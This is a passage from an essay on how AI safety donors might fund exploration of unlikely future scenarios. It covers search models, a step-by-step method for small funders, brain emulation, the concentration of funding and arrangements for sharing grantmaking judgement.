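Sandberg added a learning stage to his model in *How much should we spread out across future scenarios?*. The planner first spends a share γ of the budget studying how likely the N scenarios are, divided evenly among them, and then spends the rest on the scenarios themselves. The quality of the resulting estimates, β, runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the true odds):

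β = √(γ/N) / C

C measures how hard the odds are to learn. Since he had fitted the best exponent for dividing the budget as α ≈ 4β, the exponent after learning should be 4√(γ/N)/C. He prints √(2γ/NC²), which is smaller by a factor of 2.8 and doesn't follow from his own steps. With the exact exponents from earlier in place of his fit, learning is worth roughly this much when there are 100 scenarios:

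| How hard the odds are to learn | Best share of the budget for learning | Score (an even split scores 0.10) |
|---|---|---|
| Hard (C = 1) | None | 0.10 |
| Moderate (C = 0.1) | About 25% | 0.106 |
| Easy (C = 0.01) | About 1% | 0.14 |

Learning the odds is worthwhile only if it is fairly cheap. In the moderate case, the planner spends a quarter of the budget on learning and ends up 6% better off. Sandberg called the learning stage surprisingly inefficient and concluded that people should learn what they easily can without overdoing it.

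He doesn't mention that, under the formula, a planner can save money by grouping scenarios. The quality of the estimates depends only on γ/N, so grouping 100 scenarios into 10 gives equally good estimates for a tenth of the money.

The model leaves out most of what makes exploration valuable, though. Its planner can learn only how likely each scenario is, and even perfect knowledge of that improves the score by only about 40%. Finding a project ten times as good as the usual one improves it by 900%. People funded to explore scenarios should therefore spend most of their time finding out whether there is useful work to do, and estimate how likely a scenario is only when the answer could change the decision.

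### Which scenario to study first

The economist Martin Weitzman solved a general version of this problem in 1979. A searcher faces several closed boxes. Each costs something to open, and the searcher can keep only the best prize. Weitzman gives each box a reserve price, the sure prize that would leave the searcher indifferent between taking it and opening the box. The best plan is to open the boxes in order of reserve price, highest first, and stop when the best prize so far is higher than the reserve price of every box still closed. The model fits a small funder quite well, since such a funder usually ends up backing one scenario.

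In this invented example, each study costs a tenth of the money set aside for grants after it, and an ordinary grant in the default scenario is worth 1. If a study has probability q of finding grants worth x, and otherwise finds nothing, its reserve price is x − 0.1/q.

| Scenario | Chance of finding good grants | Value of those grants | Average value | Reserve price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 10 | 0.5 | 8 |
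| B | 50% | 3 | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| C | 2% | 10 | 0.2 | 5 |

A small funder should explore scenario A first, then C, then B. If it had to fund one without studying any of them, it should choose B. But A and C would still be worth exploring even after it found grants worth 3 in B. It could stop searching if it found grants worth 10 in A.

The order changes for a donor who can afford only one study. B is then the better choice, because its expected gain is 50% of 2, or 1, while A's is 5% of 9, or 0.45. Starting with unlikely scenarios makes sense only for funders who can keep going after a failure. The rule also assumes that each study reveals the truth and that one result gives no information about the others.

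Robust decision making, a method developed at RAND, starts from a plan instead of a list of futures. Analysts run the plan through many simulated futures, look for the conditions under which it fails, and revise it. A small funder can use a rough version on paper to choose which scenarios to explore, by picking those in which the grants it expects to make would be useless. The main objection, which Hanson gave in his 2015 proposal, is that solutions that work everywhere can be expensive, so it is often worth learning which situation you are in.

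### A method for a small funder

1. Group futures by the grants they call for, so that thinner slicing can't make a scenario look more neglected than it is.
2. Give each group a low and a high probability, and compare it with the default at both ends.
3. Ask the likely funders how much money each group gets, and why they haven't given more.
4. Name one project and one person who could do it.
5. Compare the time the work needs with the time the scenario leaves.
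6. Estimate what the work would be worth if the default happened instead.
7. Make the exploration grant, and write down beforehand what would lead to more money and what would end it.

The second step often saves the cost of a study. In the earlier invented example, the unlikely scenario is the better choice if its probability is above 0.6%. If a donor's estimate ranges from 2% to 5%, more forecasting won't change the decision, and the money is better spent looking for projects. If it ranges from 0.2% to 5%, the probability is worth studying.

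The fifth step rules out long first studies. A three-year study started in December 2026 would finish at the end of 2029, by which time AI may already be doing most AI research. A first study should take months and can be quite rough. If it is good, it can lead to a fuller one. Few small funders should begin at the scale of the brain emulation survey by Max Schons and his colleagues, who put in more than 3,500 hours, about two years of one person's work, and spoke to more than 50 researchers.

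Transfer, in the sixth step, is how useful the work would be if the default scenario happens instead, and it protects the donor against getting the probability wrong. If work for the unlikely scenario is half as useful as ordinary default work when the default happens, the break-even probability in the example falls from 0.6% to 0.3%. Montgomery and Nelson give a case of strong transfer. In 2001, American officials simulated a smallpox attack in an exercise called Dark Winter. They learned that hospitals had no spare capacity, that federal and state officials would clash, and that planners had treated the public only as victims. These lessons also apply to natural epidemics.

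A signpost is an observation, named in advance, that would move money towards a scenario or away from it. It is useful only if whether it appears would change the decision. Suppose a donor gives a scenario a 1% chance, and some event by the end of 2028 is 50% likely if the scenario is on its way and 10% likely if it isn't. If the event happens, the probability rises to 4.8%, and the donor should fund work on the scenario. If it doesn't, the probability falls to 0.56%, just under the 0.6% break-even point, and the donor should not. If the event were instead 40% likely without the scenario, the probability would stay at about 1% whether or not the event happened.

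The stopping rule should depend on money as well as evidence. A donor might decide to spend at most $100,000 on exploration, and to stop earlier if two studies in a row turn up no project worth funding. Without a spending limit, exploration is easy to prolong, since nearly every study ends with a recommendation for another.

### Four scenarios compared

The table applies the method to four of the most discussed scenarios. The odds, except those for brain emulation, come from forecasts already described. The other rows are suggestions.

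| | Long plateau | Negotiated pause | AI led from China | Brain emulation first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds | Over 10% that AI matching top experts comes after 2050 (Kokotajlo) | 5–20% for the AI Futures Project's plan or something like it | 10% for a decisive Chinese lead if AI automates its own research by 2027, 50% if by 2045 (Taylor) | About 1% (illustration, explained below) |
| Question for a first study | Which current grants would still be worth making if progress stopped for ten years? | How could each government check the other's AI chips? | Who works on AI safety in China, and what do they lack? | Would copied workers be cheaper than people or ordinary AI? |
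| Time the work needs | A few years, with little hurry | Years, before any talks begin | Years, to build trust and train people | Decades for the technology, months for the first study |
| Value if the default happens | Moderate | High, if it slows a race | Moderate | Low, and possibly negative |
| Signpost for more money | The best models improve at under half their recent pace for a year | Washington and Beijing open formal talks on inspections | A Chinese company makes advanced chips in large numbers | A simulated insect learns something new |
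| Reason to stop | AI takes over most AI research | Both governments rule out any inspection | An American company automates AI research far ahead of China | AI does most jobs before anyone has mapped a mouse brain |

A pause is likely enough that a donor doesn't need to study its odds. If the default scenario has a 60% chance and $200 million in funding, and returns are logarithmic, an extra dollar does more good in a 5% scenario until that scenario has $17 million, or in a 20% scenario until it has $67 million. Nobody has published a spending figure for work on a pause, so a donor would first need to find out whether it already has that much, and then what more money could buy. Checking AI chips looks promising because it needs years of work before any treaty, and governments could also use it to enforce export limits.

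A study of the plateau could be cheap, since it mostly means checking which existing grants rely on AI getting much better soon. Its results would be useful in most scenarios where AI improves slowly. I expect it to redirect less money than a study of a pause, because a plateau leaves people plenty of time to respond once they notice it.

The odds that AI development is led from China depend heavily on when transformative AI arrives, so a donor should first settle on a range of dates. A donor who expects transformative AI by 2028 has little reason to explore this scenario, because a new research group in Beijing couldn't do much by then.

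### Brain emulation

Hanson says in the 2015 proposal that nobody had intentionally funded his work on *The Age of Em*, and that it took little besides his time, which a tenured professor can mostly spend as he likes. The book covers the physics of computer hardware, wages, cities, law, friendship and mating. He had found that applying standard results from many disciplines produced insights faster than building formal models. He mostly described the society that would follow emulation, because the transition was hard to forecast. A half-finished emulation is worth little, so the change could come abruptly.

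Other people have since studied the technology much more than the society. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, measured progress since Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom published a roadmap in 2008. Mapping one neuron and its connections cost about $16,500 for the first worm brain and costs roughly $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. But nobody has yet recorded the firing of every neuron in any animal's brain. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation, and their report leaves out ethical and social questions.

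Some costs have fallen very fast. In Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons recalls a 2023 estimate that mapping the whole mouse brain would take up to 17 years and cost $7–21 billion for human proofreading alone. He now thinks it could take about five years and cost $100 million, thanks to cheaper microscopy, coloured protein tags that tell neurons apart, and AI that traces them.

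Working models of brains are still crude. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, at 1/120th of real speed. They guessed the wiring from an MRI scan and used far fewer connections per neuron than a real brain has. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) reports that the company Eon Systems showed a simulated fly in March 2026 that walks and grooms itself, driven by a copy of a real fly's 139,255 neurons. The simulated fly can't form memories. A simulated insect that learns would be a good signpost because the missing piece is the rules by which connections change with experience, and more wiring data won't supply them.

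*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 forum post, is close to a model exploration study. One person wrote it with help from an AI system, relying mainly on the work of Zanichelli and colleagues. The post puts spending on emulation itself in the low tens of millions of dollars a year, and quotes Schons's guess that the first human emulation might come in the late 2040s for tens of billions of dollars, with error bars of 20 to 50 years. If AI reached human level first, emulation would still take at least another six months, and probably more than a year, because researchers would have to grow neurons in dishes and test the method on mice.

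Emulation can probably come first only if ordinary AI takes a long time. Kokotajlo's forecast puts more than 10% probability on it taking until after 2050. If emulation came first in a tenth of those cases, its overall chance of coming first would be about 1%. The tenth is only an illustration. Whatever the exact fraction, a bet on emulation is mostly a bet on a long plateau or a pause in AI progress.

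The post also tests Hanson's economics. Running one emulation would take 10,000 to 40,000 of the AI chips standard in 2023, at about $40,000 an hour, while a senior professional costs about $200 an hour. Copied workers would not take over the economy at those prices. But computing gets cheaper. If its price halved every two years, an emulation would cost as little as the professional after about 15 years, which is before Schons's date for the first one. The price is therefore a strong objection to emulations arriving soon after advanced AI, but a weak one to their arriving in the 2040s in a world without it. In the early case, they would also have to compete with AI that is far cheaper than people.

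The author then estimates what an investment made before advanced AI would achieve, and finds value mainly in a world where governments have stopped AI development. The steps for a $100 million investment are:

- a 10% chance that trusted human copies would be useful for safety at all
- a 10% chance, given that, of a global moratorium
- a 0.3% chance that getting emulations about nine days earlier makes the difference between having them and the moratorium collapsing first
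- a 10-point fall in the risk of catastrophe if they arrive in time

Multiplying these together gives three millionths of a percentage point for every $1 million. By the same method, a $10 million investment is five times as good per dollar and a $1 billion investment is six times worse. These figures imply an η of 0.7 to 0.8, between the square root and the logarithm. The whole result depends on a guess of 10% for each of the first two steps. On this estimate, a small donor does better per dollar than a large one, but the author still thinks the safety case for emulation is weak.

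Work on emulation may even do harm. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that a finished emulation would be very good, but that solving between 5% and 95% of the problem would mostly give AI developers new ideas. One reply largely agrees but makes an exception for mapping the brain's wiring. The 2026 post estimates that spending $100 million on emulation would bring advanced AI forward by about a day. That harm would be small, but so would the benefit of getting emulations nine days earlier.

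Funding the technology is a poor choice for the donor with $500,000. If the default has a 60% probability and $200 million in funding, a 1% scenario that already has $20 million is worth a sixth as much per dollar under logarithmic returns. The study of consequences is more neglected. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a short summary from the same project, lists dozens of possible projects costing from $100,000 to $10 billion, and none of them deals with law, safety or the rights of copied people. If everything spent on such questions so far is worth $500,000, the donor's $500,000 would be worth about 1.2 times as much there as in the default, on the mixed returns curve described earlier. That advantage is small, and it disappears if the work is a little less useful than average. A $50,000 study of the questions the 2026 post leaves out, such as whether emulations would have moral standing,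 makes more sense than putting in the whole sum.

Whoever pays for a study should also consider whether people will read it, because even a study that answers the question well may not change where money goes. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the 2026 post called it correct and important but said almost nobody was reading it. The commenter thought people had dismissed it because it looked AI-written, and suggested that the author explain at the top how much of the thinking was human.

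### A grant to study AI as ordinary software

Hanson's next project did get a grant. He wrote the proposal for the Future of Life Institute in May 2015, but it was Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) that funded it, in June 2016. The grant was $264,525 over three years, and Open Philanthropy added $12,910 in 2017 to cover the higher cost of releasing him from teaching, for a total of $277,435. About a third of the original budget paid an assistant, and most of the rest paid for a quarter of Hanson's academic year and half of his summers.

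*AI As Software Grant* sets out Hanson's three-year plan to study a scenario in which human-level AI comes from the steady accumulation of ordinary software tools, with no single company or government in control. In the first year he would collect what engineers know about the cost and productivity of software. In the second he would apply it to AI systems near human level, and in the third he would write up the results, perhaps as a book. He expected this transition to be easier to forecast than a transition to brain emulations, because software below human level is already worth a great deal. He also invited readers to say, in terms an engineer or economist would recognise, how future AI would differ from the software of the previous 70 years.

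*George Mason University — Research into Future Artificial Intelligence Scenarios* gives Open Philanthropy's reasons for funding Hanson's study of one scenario. The staff didn't think the scenario was necessarily the most likely one, but they wanted more scenarios studied and hoped this study would be a model for others. Hanson already had a plan, and they believed that he would turn to other research without the money and that no other funder was about to step in, so they weren't worried about crowding out other funders. Their main worry was that the scenario might later look "foreseeably very unlikely", because advanced AI could turn out to be very different from other software.

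That worry was largely justified. The strongest AI systems today come from training very large neural networks, which engineers do not write piece by piece like ordinary software. The other half of the scenario has proved more accurate, since several companies in at least two countries are competing to build the most advanced systems.

Hanson doesn't seem to have published the book. *Testing The Automation Revolution Hypothesis* (Scholl and Hanson, 2019) came out about six months after the three-year grant ended. It examined 1,505 expert reports on how automated 832 American job types were between 1999 and 2019. The same familiar job features predicted automation throughout, which is evidence against a revolution having started by 2019. The paper may not have come from the grant, but it addresses a related question and measures something Hanson had just told AI Impacts he would like people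 to track as a possible sign of AI progress. There is little public evidence that the paper or the grant changed what anyone funded.

This doesn't make the grant a mistake. A $277,435 study is worth it to a foundation with $50 million to redirect if it has at least a 0.06% chance of finding grants ten times as good. A donor with $500,000 to redirect would need a 6% chance. So a study of this size suited a large funder, and a small donor should have looked for one that cost a fifth as much.

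Open Philanthropy planned to follow up by asking whether Hanson had found an assistant, how the book was going, and whether the progress seemed useful to its staff. These are sensible questions about a researcher, and the last is partly about the subject. But nobody wrote down which findings would lead the foundation to spend more on that scenario or stop considering it.

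## What changes when many funders choose separately

Hanson got his grant from the field's largest funder, whose staff believed nobody else was about to pay for the work. That funder, now Coefficient Giving, still gives far more than any other, so a project it passes over often can't find money elsewhere. Small funders can support some of those projects, but only if they judge for themselves, and each one that does also gives bad projects another chance to get money.

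### Who pays for the field's work

Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that the organisation directed over $1 billion in 2025 across all its causes, including global health and farm animals. More than $200 million of it came from donors other than Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Spending on technical AI safety rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. Early in 2025, Todd estimated that Good Ventures supplied over half of all philanthropic money for AI safety, and that many organisations got about 80% of their budgets from it.

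Such figures go out of date quickly. In March 2026 the chief executive, Alexander Berger, warned that the organisation's AI giving might not grow dramatically that year, but that giving turned out to be on track to roughly triple. A donor who calculated p/R from the previous year's accounts would have badly underestimated R.

The next-largest funders are much smaller. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors and pools some of their money, had six people making AI grants in November 2025. The Survival and Flourishing Fund mostly distributes money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Lewars, the adviser to wealthy donors, estimates that Coefficient Giving spends at least ten times as much on AI safety as almost any other funder. Julian Hazell, who works at Coefficient Giving, estimated that 30 to 60 people worldwide seriously evaluate AI safety grants.

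Two far larger pools of money are on the way. The OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI, held shares and rights to shares worth $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes a New York Times report on the foundation's tax filing. It gave away about $41 million that year, though it had started the year with only $14 million on hand. IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026) reports that the foundation has since approved $1 billion of grants in eight months and paid out several hundred million. Most of that probably lies outside the field, because two of the foundation's three priority programmes are life sciences and help for civil society. The third is "AI resilience", for which the foundation was finalising more than $130 million of grants when Wojciech Zaremba wrote its statement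 on the subject, *AI 時代的韌性*.

The other pool comes from Anthropic, whose shares began trading on 19 November 2026. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that the seven founders have pledged 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offering price, and that the company is putting 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund. UA.News' *Anthropic's IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* estimates that fund at about $80 billion, staff pledges at $23 billion and the company's matching gifts at $53 billion.

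These sums are not yet reliable enough to plan on. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and the founders can withdraw their pledges, according to Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet*. The share price is also volatile. It fell to $73.85 on 25 November and closed at $106.45 five days later, according to finanzen.at's *Anthropic Stock Is Following SpaceX's Path. Should Investors Be Concerned?* (2026). For the fund's roughly 850 million shares, that is a difference of about $28 billion, more than three times what Coefficient Giving has given to all causes since 2014.

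The fund's first commitment is $200 million to study what AI does to workers. The staff's own gifts will probably go to organisations linked to effective altruism and to AI safety research. If the staff give the way the field already does, R will grow fastest in the default scenario, and small funders will have a stronger reason in 2027 to fund work on other scenarios.

### One organisation's gaps

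A funder this large influences people who have never applied to it. Lewars says he has sat in strategy meetings where organisations asked "what will Coefficient Giving think of that?" Organisations therefore drop some projects before anyone writes a proposal, and these projects would not appear in any list of rejected grants.

Other gaps are easier to see. In January 2025 Todd listed work that Good Ventures had recently stopped funding, including many Republican-leaning think tanks, research on whether digital minds can be conscious, and many think tanks outside the United States that didn't want to seem under American influence. The list is nearly two years old, and each decision may have been sensible. But an agreement to pause AI would need support from Republicans too, research on digital minds covers the moral standing of brain emulations, and the think tanks outside the United States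 could matter a great deal for preparing for AI led from China.

A small funder should treat refusals by several competent people as strong evidence against a scenario only if each of them judged it separately. If one organisation declined and four smaller donors followed its advice, their five refusals reflect only one judgement.

Berger's letter describes Coefficient Giving's approach to AI as "diversified", favouring work that would be useful in many different futures, and in July he said he saw a great deal of room for other organisations. Coefficient Giving has also estimated that the opportunities it recommends to outside donors are typically two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' last dollar on AI safety. It is raising money from those donors, so it has a reason to overstate the value of these opportunities, but the estimate is plausible because outside donors can fund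 things that Good Ventures can't or won't.

The new AI fortunes could leave a different gap, in funding for political work on a pause. A negotiated pause would probably reduce the value of OpenAI and Anthropic shares, so a foundation that owns little else would be funding work that reduces its own assets. La Nación's *La mayor donación de riqueza de la historia moderna* (2026) adds that Anthropic has ruled out political donations from its fund and that American law bars the OpenAI Foundation from making them. Some of their leaders are open to caution. Anthropic's chief executive has called for a voluntary slowdown, and Paul Christiano, a longtime AI risk researcher, joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September. Still, a small donor can reasonably expect political work on a pause to stay short of money for longer than technical research.

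### An assumption that nobody questions

In *How much Diversity of AGI-Risk Organizations is Optimal?*, Peter McCluskey (2015) worried that all the researchers might rely on the same false assumption, one that no prominent person had thought to question. He wasn't very concerned about the dispute over foom, because there were influential people on both sides and he expected research to cover both before long. Two years later, however, Hanson was complaining that the debate had all but stopped.

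McCluskey's comparison was with Xanadu, the leading project of the 1980s to build something like the World Wide Web. Its developers assumed it had to make money. Hardware was expensive, and in the last years of the Cold War most people treated owning software like owning a farm or a factory, so hardly anyone imagined valuable software could be free. The few who did were too eccentric to win many converts. McCluskey didn't think this was the main reason Xanadu accomplished so little, but he concluded that people should pay attention to similarly eccentric views about AI risk.

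The p/R rule doesn't help here, because nobody can assign a probability to a scenario nobody has thought of. A donor can only make it more likely that someone will notice the mistake, by funding people who disagree with the field and don't depend on it for their next job. McCluskey wanted to fund one or two new groups a year. He gave 75–80% of his donations to an organisation that trains people to reason better, partly because its graduates might start such groups. He also observed that a field dominated by a few funders tends to explore fewer ideas, and that the new groups of 2015 were mostly getting a few large grants, which probably steered them towards mainstream views.

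If forced to guess the mistake, he would have said it was a wrong idea of how intelligence works or how people would build AI. That was a fairly good guess, since by Ord's account the field's older default scenario, in which one program rewrites its own code, was about the wrong kind of machine.

### The case for more funders

In 2026 Lewars argued that two Coefficient Givings would be better than one twice the size. He tests whether a field is too concentrated by asking whether anyone else could become an organisation's main funder if the current one left. For many organisations nobody could, so one programme officer's uncertain judgement can decide whether they survive. A scandal or bad investment at the largest funder would hurt the whole field at once. The FTX Foundation, a big new funder, supplied only a small part of the money, but it did a lot of damage when it collapsed in 2022 along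 with the cryptocurrency exchange behind it.

Lewars also doubts that any large grantmaker can more than double its giving in a year, so if all the money goes to one grantmaker, some of it may have to wait. An organisation that assesses $100 million grants is rarely good at $100,000 ones, which need faster decisions and more tolerance of failure. He wants perhaps a dozen serious rival grantmakers, not a hundred.

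Lewars runs a firm that advises major donors, and he manages a global health fund that gives away about $3 million a year, with a goal of $50–100 million. He acknowledges that this gives him a stake and suggests that readers discount his argument accordingly.

The post that called for "unhobbled" donors, meaning donors free of the legal and reputational limits on large funders, makes a related case for small ones. Its author expects the new foundations to have too few staff at first to start organisations, so they will have to choose from existing ones. The author says existing large funders are good at making second and third grants to proven organisations but worse at making first grants.

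That author has an interest too, since they work on communications, policy and field-building, which are among the things they want donors to fund. They also admit they are less sure how large the effects are and what existing funders are doing. Coefficient Giving's history partly contradicts the claim about first cheques. In 2019 it gave $250,000 to a student side project with five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. That project became MATS, a training programme that now takes around 100 people at a time. (Berger's wife has worked at MATS since December 2025.) But Coefficient Giving was much smaller then, and it admits in its letter that growth will tempt it to be more cautious.

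Both arguments depend on the new funders thinking for themselves. The unhobbled-donors post argues that many individuals follow the same advisers as the large funders, and that pooled funds average away the differences between donors. Anthropic's staff could have the same problem on a much larger scale. Five thousand people who share an employer and many friends, and who often delegate to the same few advisers, will make far fewer than five thousand independent judgements.

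### Ten judgements instead of one

An invented example shows what independence is worth and what it costs. Suppose each funder has a 30% chance of approving a good but strange project, and a 5% chance of wrongly approving a harmful one. If each has a chance p of saying yes, the chance that at least one of n independent funders does is

1 − (1 − p)^n

| Who decides | Good strange project gets money | Harmful project gets money |
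|---|---|---|
| One funder, whatever its budget | 30% | 5% |
| Two independent funders | 51% | 10% |
| Ten funders, eight of whom follow the same adviser | 66% | 14% |
| Ten independent funders | 97% | 40% |
| Ten independent funders, if at least two must approve | 85% | 9% |

The first two rows illustrate Lewars's argument numerically, since doubling a funder's budget doesn't give it a second opinion. In the third row, ten donors make only three separate judgements. If all ten followed the same adviser, they would do no better than the single funder.

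The 40% is an example of what Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named the unilateralist's curse. When any one of several funders can act alone, the most optimistic one decides for everybody, so a harmful project can go ahead because one funder misjudges it, even if nine careful funders say no.

Whether a 97% chance of funding a good project justifies a 40% chance of funding a harmful one depends on how much damage the harmful one does. If one strange proposal in ten is harmful, ten independent funders are better than one unless a harmful project does more than about 17 times as much damage as a good one does good. Once that ratio is above about three and a half, requiring a second approval is better than letting any one funder go ahead.

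Most grants to explore unlikely scenarios are far below that. If a desk study of a long plateau or of the economics of copied workers turns out badly, the donor loses a salary and a few readers' time is wasted. Donors can fund such studies without asking anyone's permission.

Publicity is riskier because nobody can take it back. Cotton-Barratt and Ord worried that warnings about self-improving AI could encourage someone to build it, and one donor who paid for videos could spread that idea too widely for ten cautious donors to contain. Similarly, a clumsy campaign for a pause, funded by a single enthusiast, could turn one American party against the idea for years. Work on emulation technology carries the same kind of risk if, as some people fear, half-finished results mostly help AI developers.

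A grant for a desk study can end up publicizing something dangerous if the researcher discovers it. The funder can decide on publication separately from the study, and ask for two outside readers before making that decision.

Donors can apply the two-approval rule without a committee. A donor considering a risky project can describe it to a few other funders and ask whether they would pay for it if they had the money. They should answer before hearing what the donor thinks, since otherwise the second approval may only repeat the first. If none of them would fund it, the donor should suspect that they are the one in ten who has misjudged it. Lewars defends having several large funders on similar grounds, arguing that funders who compare notes hardly act alone, whereas a single dominant funder has no equal to talk it out of a mistake.

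Having more funders also means weaker vetting, at least at first. Lewars expects new foundations to choose worse than experienced ones and to hire each other's staff, because there are so few good grantmakers. Even a large funder like Coefficient Giving had only three people investigating technical AI safety grants in November 2025, for more than $140 million in a year. But those three see hundreds of proposals and can compare them, while a new donor may see four.

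Duplicated grants are a simpler problem. Two grantmakers sometimes write large cheques to the same organisation without knowing it, which a donor can usually avoid by asking the applicant who else is considering the project. (This also shows whether the grant would crowd out another.)

### Forty donors with the same spreadsheet

Funders who each reason well can still overfund a scenario together. In the earlier emulation example, filling the gap in the unlikely scenario took $8 million. Suppose forty donors with $500,000 each read the example, agree with it, and give in the same week. Sixteen would have been enough. All forty raise the scenario's funding to $22 million, where the next dollar does less than half as much good as it would in the default scenario.

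If the donors give one after another and announce their grants, the seventeenth can see that the funding gap has been filled. If they can't see each other's grants, each could decide at random, with a 40% chance of giving to the scenario, and the total would usually come out within about $2 million of the target. Real donors disagree about the odds, which spreads their grants out without any rule. Another drawback of relying on the same adviser is that the adviser sends them all to the same place at once.

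### Arrangements for sharing money and judgement

The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses a process designed to keep its recommenders' opinions separate. Several recommenders read the applications, and each draws a curve for every applicant showing how much good they think each further dollar would do (the f′(a) of the planner's rule). A computer program then gives each recommender part of the budget and lets them take turns. On each turn, the program gives a small sum to the applicant whose next dollar that recommender values most, counting what the others have already given. The recommenders discuss the results and can change their curves, and the donors decide how much money to put behind each recommender.

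Suppose one recommender scores a study of brain emulation 10 and another scores it 0, while both score an ordinary safety team 6. A committee that averages the scores gives the study 5 and funds the team. In the fund's process, the first recommender pays for the study and the second pays for the team. This process suits unlikely scenarios, where one person often sees something that the others don't. It also allows one person's mistake to result in a grant, and the discussion is the main protection against that. There seems to be no published comparison of the fund's grants with those of a fund that decides by consensus.

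Regranting is simpler. A large donor gives several people a budget each and lets them choose how to spend it. The donor gets several judgements without hiring anyone, and the regrantors can pay for small projects that a foundation would never look at. Four people funded the start of Timaeus this way through the Manifund platform, but that is only one case in favour of regranting. Coefficient Giving uses regranting for some large programmes, but says in its letter that it doubts moving grantmakers from its own payroll to someone else's saves much.

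Donor lotteries, which give a small donor a chance to direct a full-sized grant, can work by pooling. Several people put in money, and a random draw, weighted by what each gave, picks one of them to decide where it all goes. Only the winner has to do any research, and they can justify spending weeks on it. At least one winner has funded work on an unlikely disaster. Adam Gleave, who won a $100,000 lottery in 2017, gave most of it to ALLFED, a group that works on how to feed people after a catastrophe such as a nuclear winter. If the donors would have chosen differently, letting one person direct the whole pool makes the grants less varied in any one year, and the variety returns only over many lotteries.

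The unhobbled-donors post proposes a fourth arrangement, in which a large funder that decides to expand a project repays the people who paid for its start, so they could start something else. If one early grant in ten succeeds, a donor who gets back only the cost of the successes loses 90% of the money in one round, so a successful grant would have to return ten times its cost for the donor to break even. A large funder could easily afford this. Ten times the $143,000 that started Timaeus is under 1% of the $160 million that Coefficient Giving later gave to the merged organisation.

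No large AI safety funder seems to do this routinely. The practice also gives early donors who hope for repayment a reason to choose projects they think the large funder will like, which removes the independence that made them useful. The large funder could reduce this problem by paying more for projects it had once turned down.
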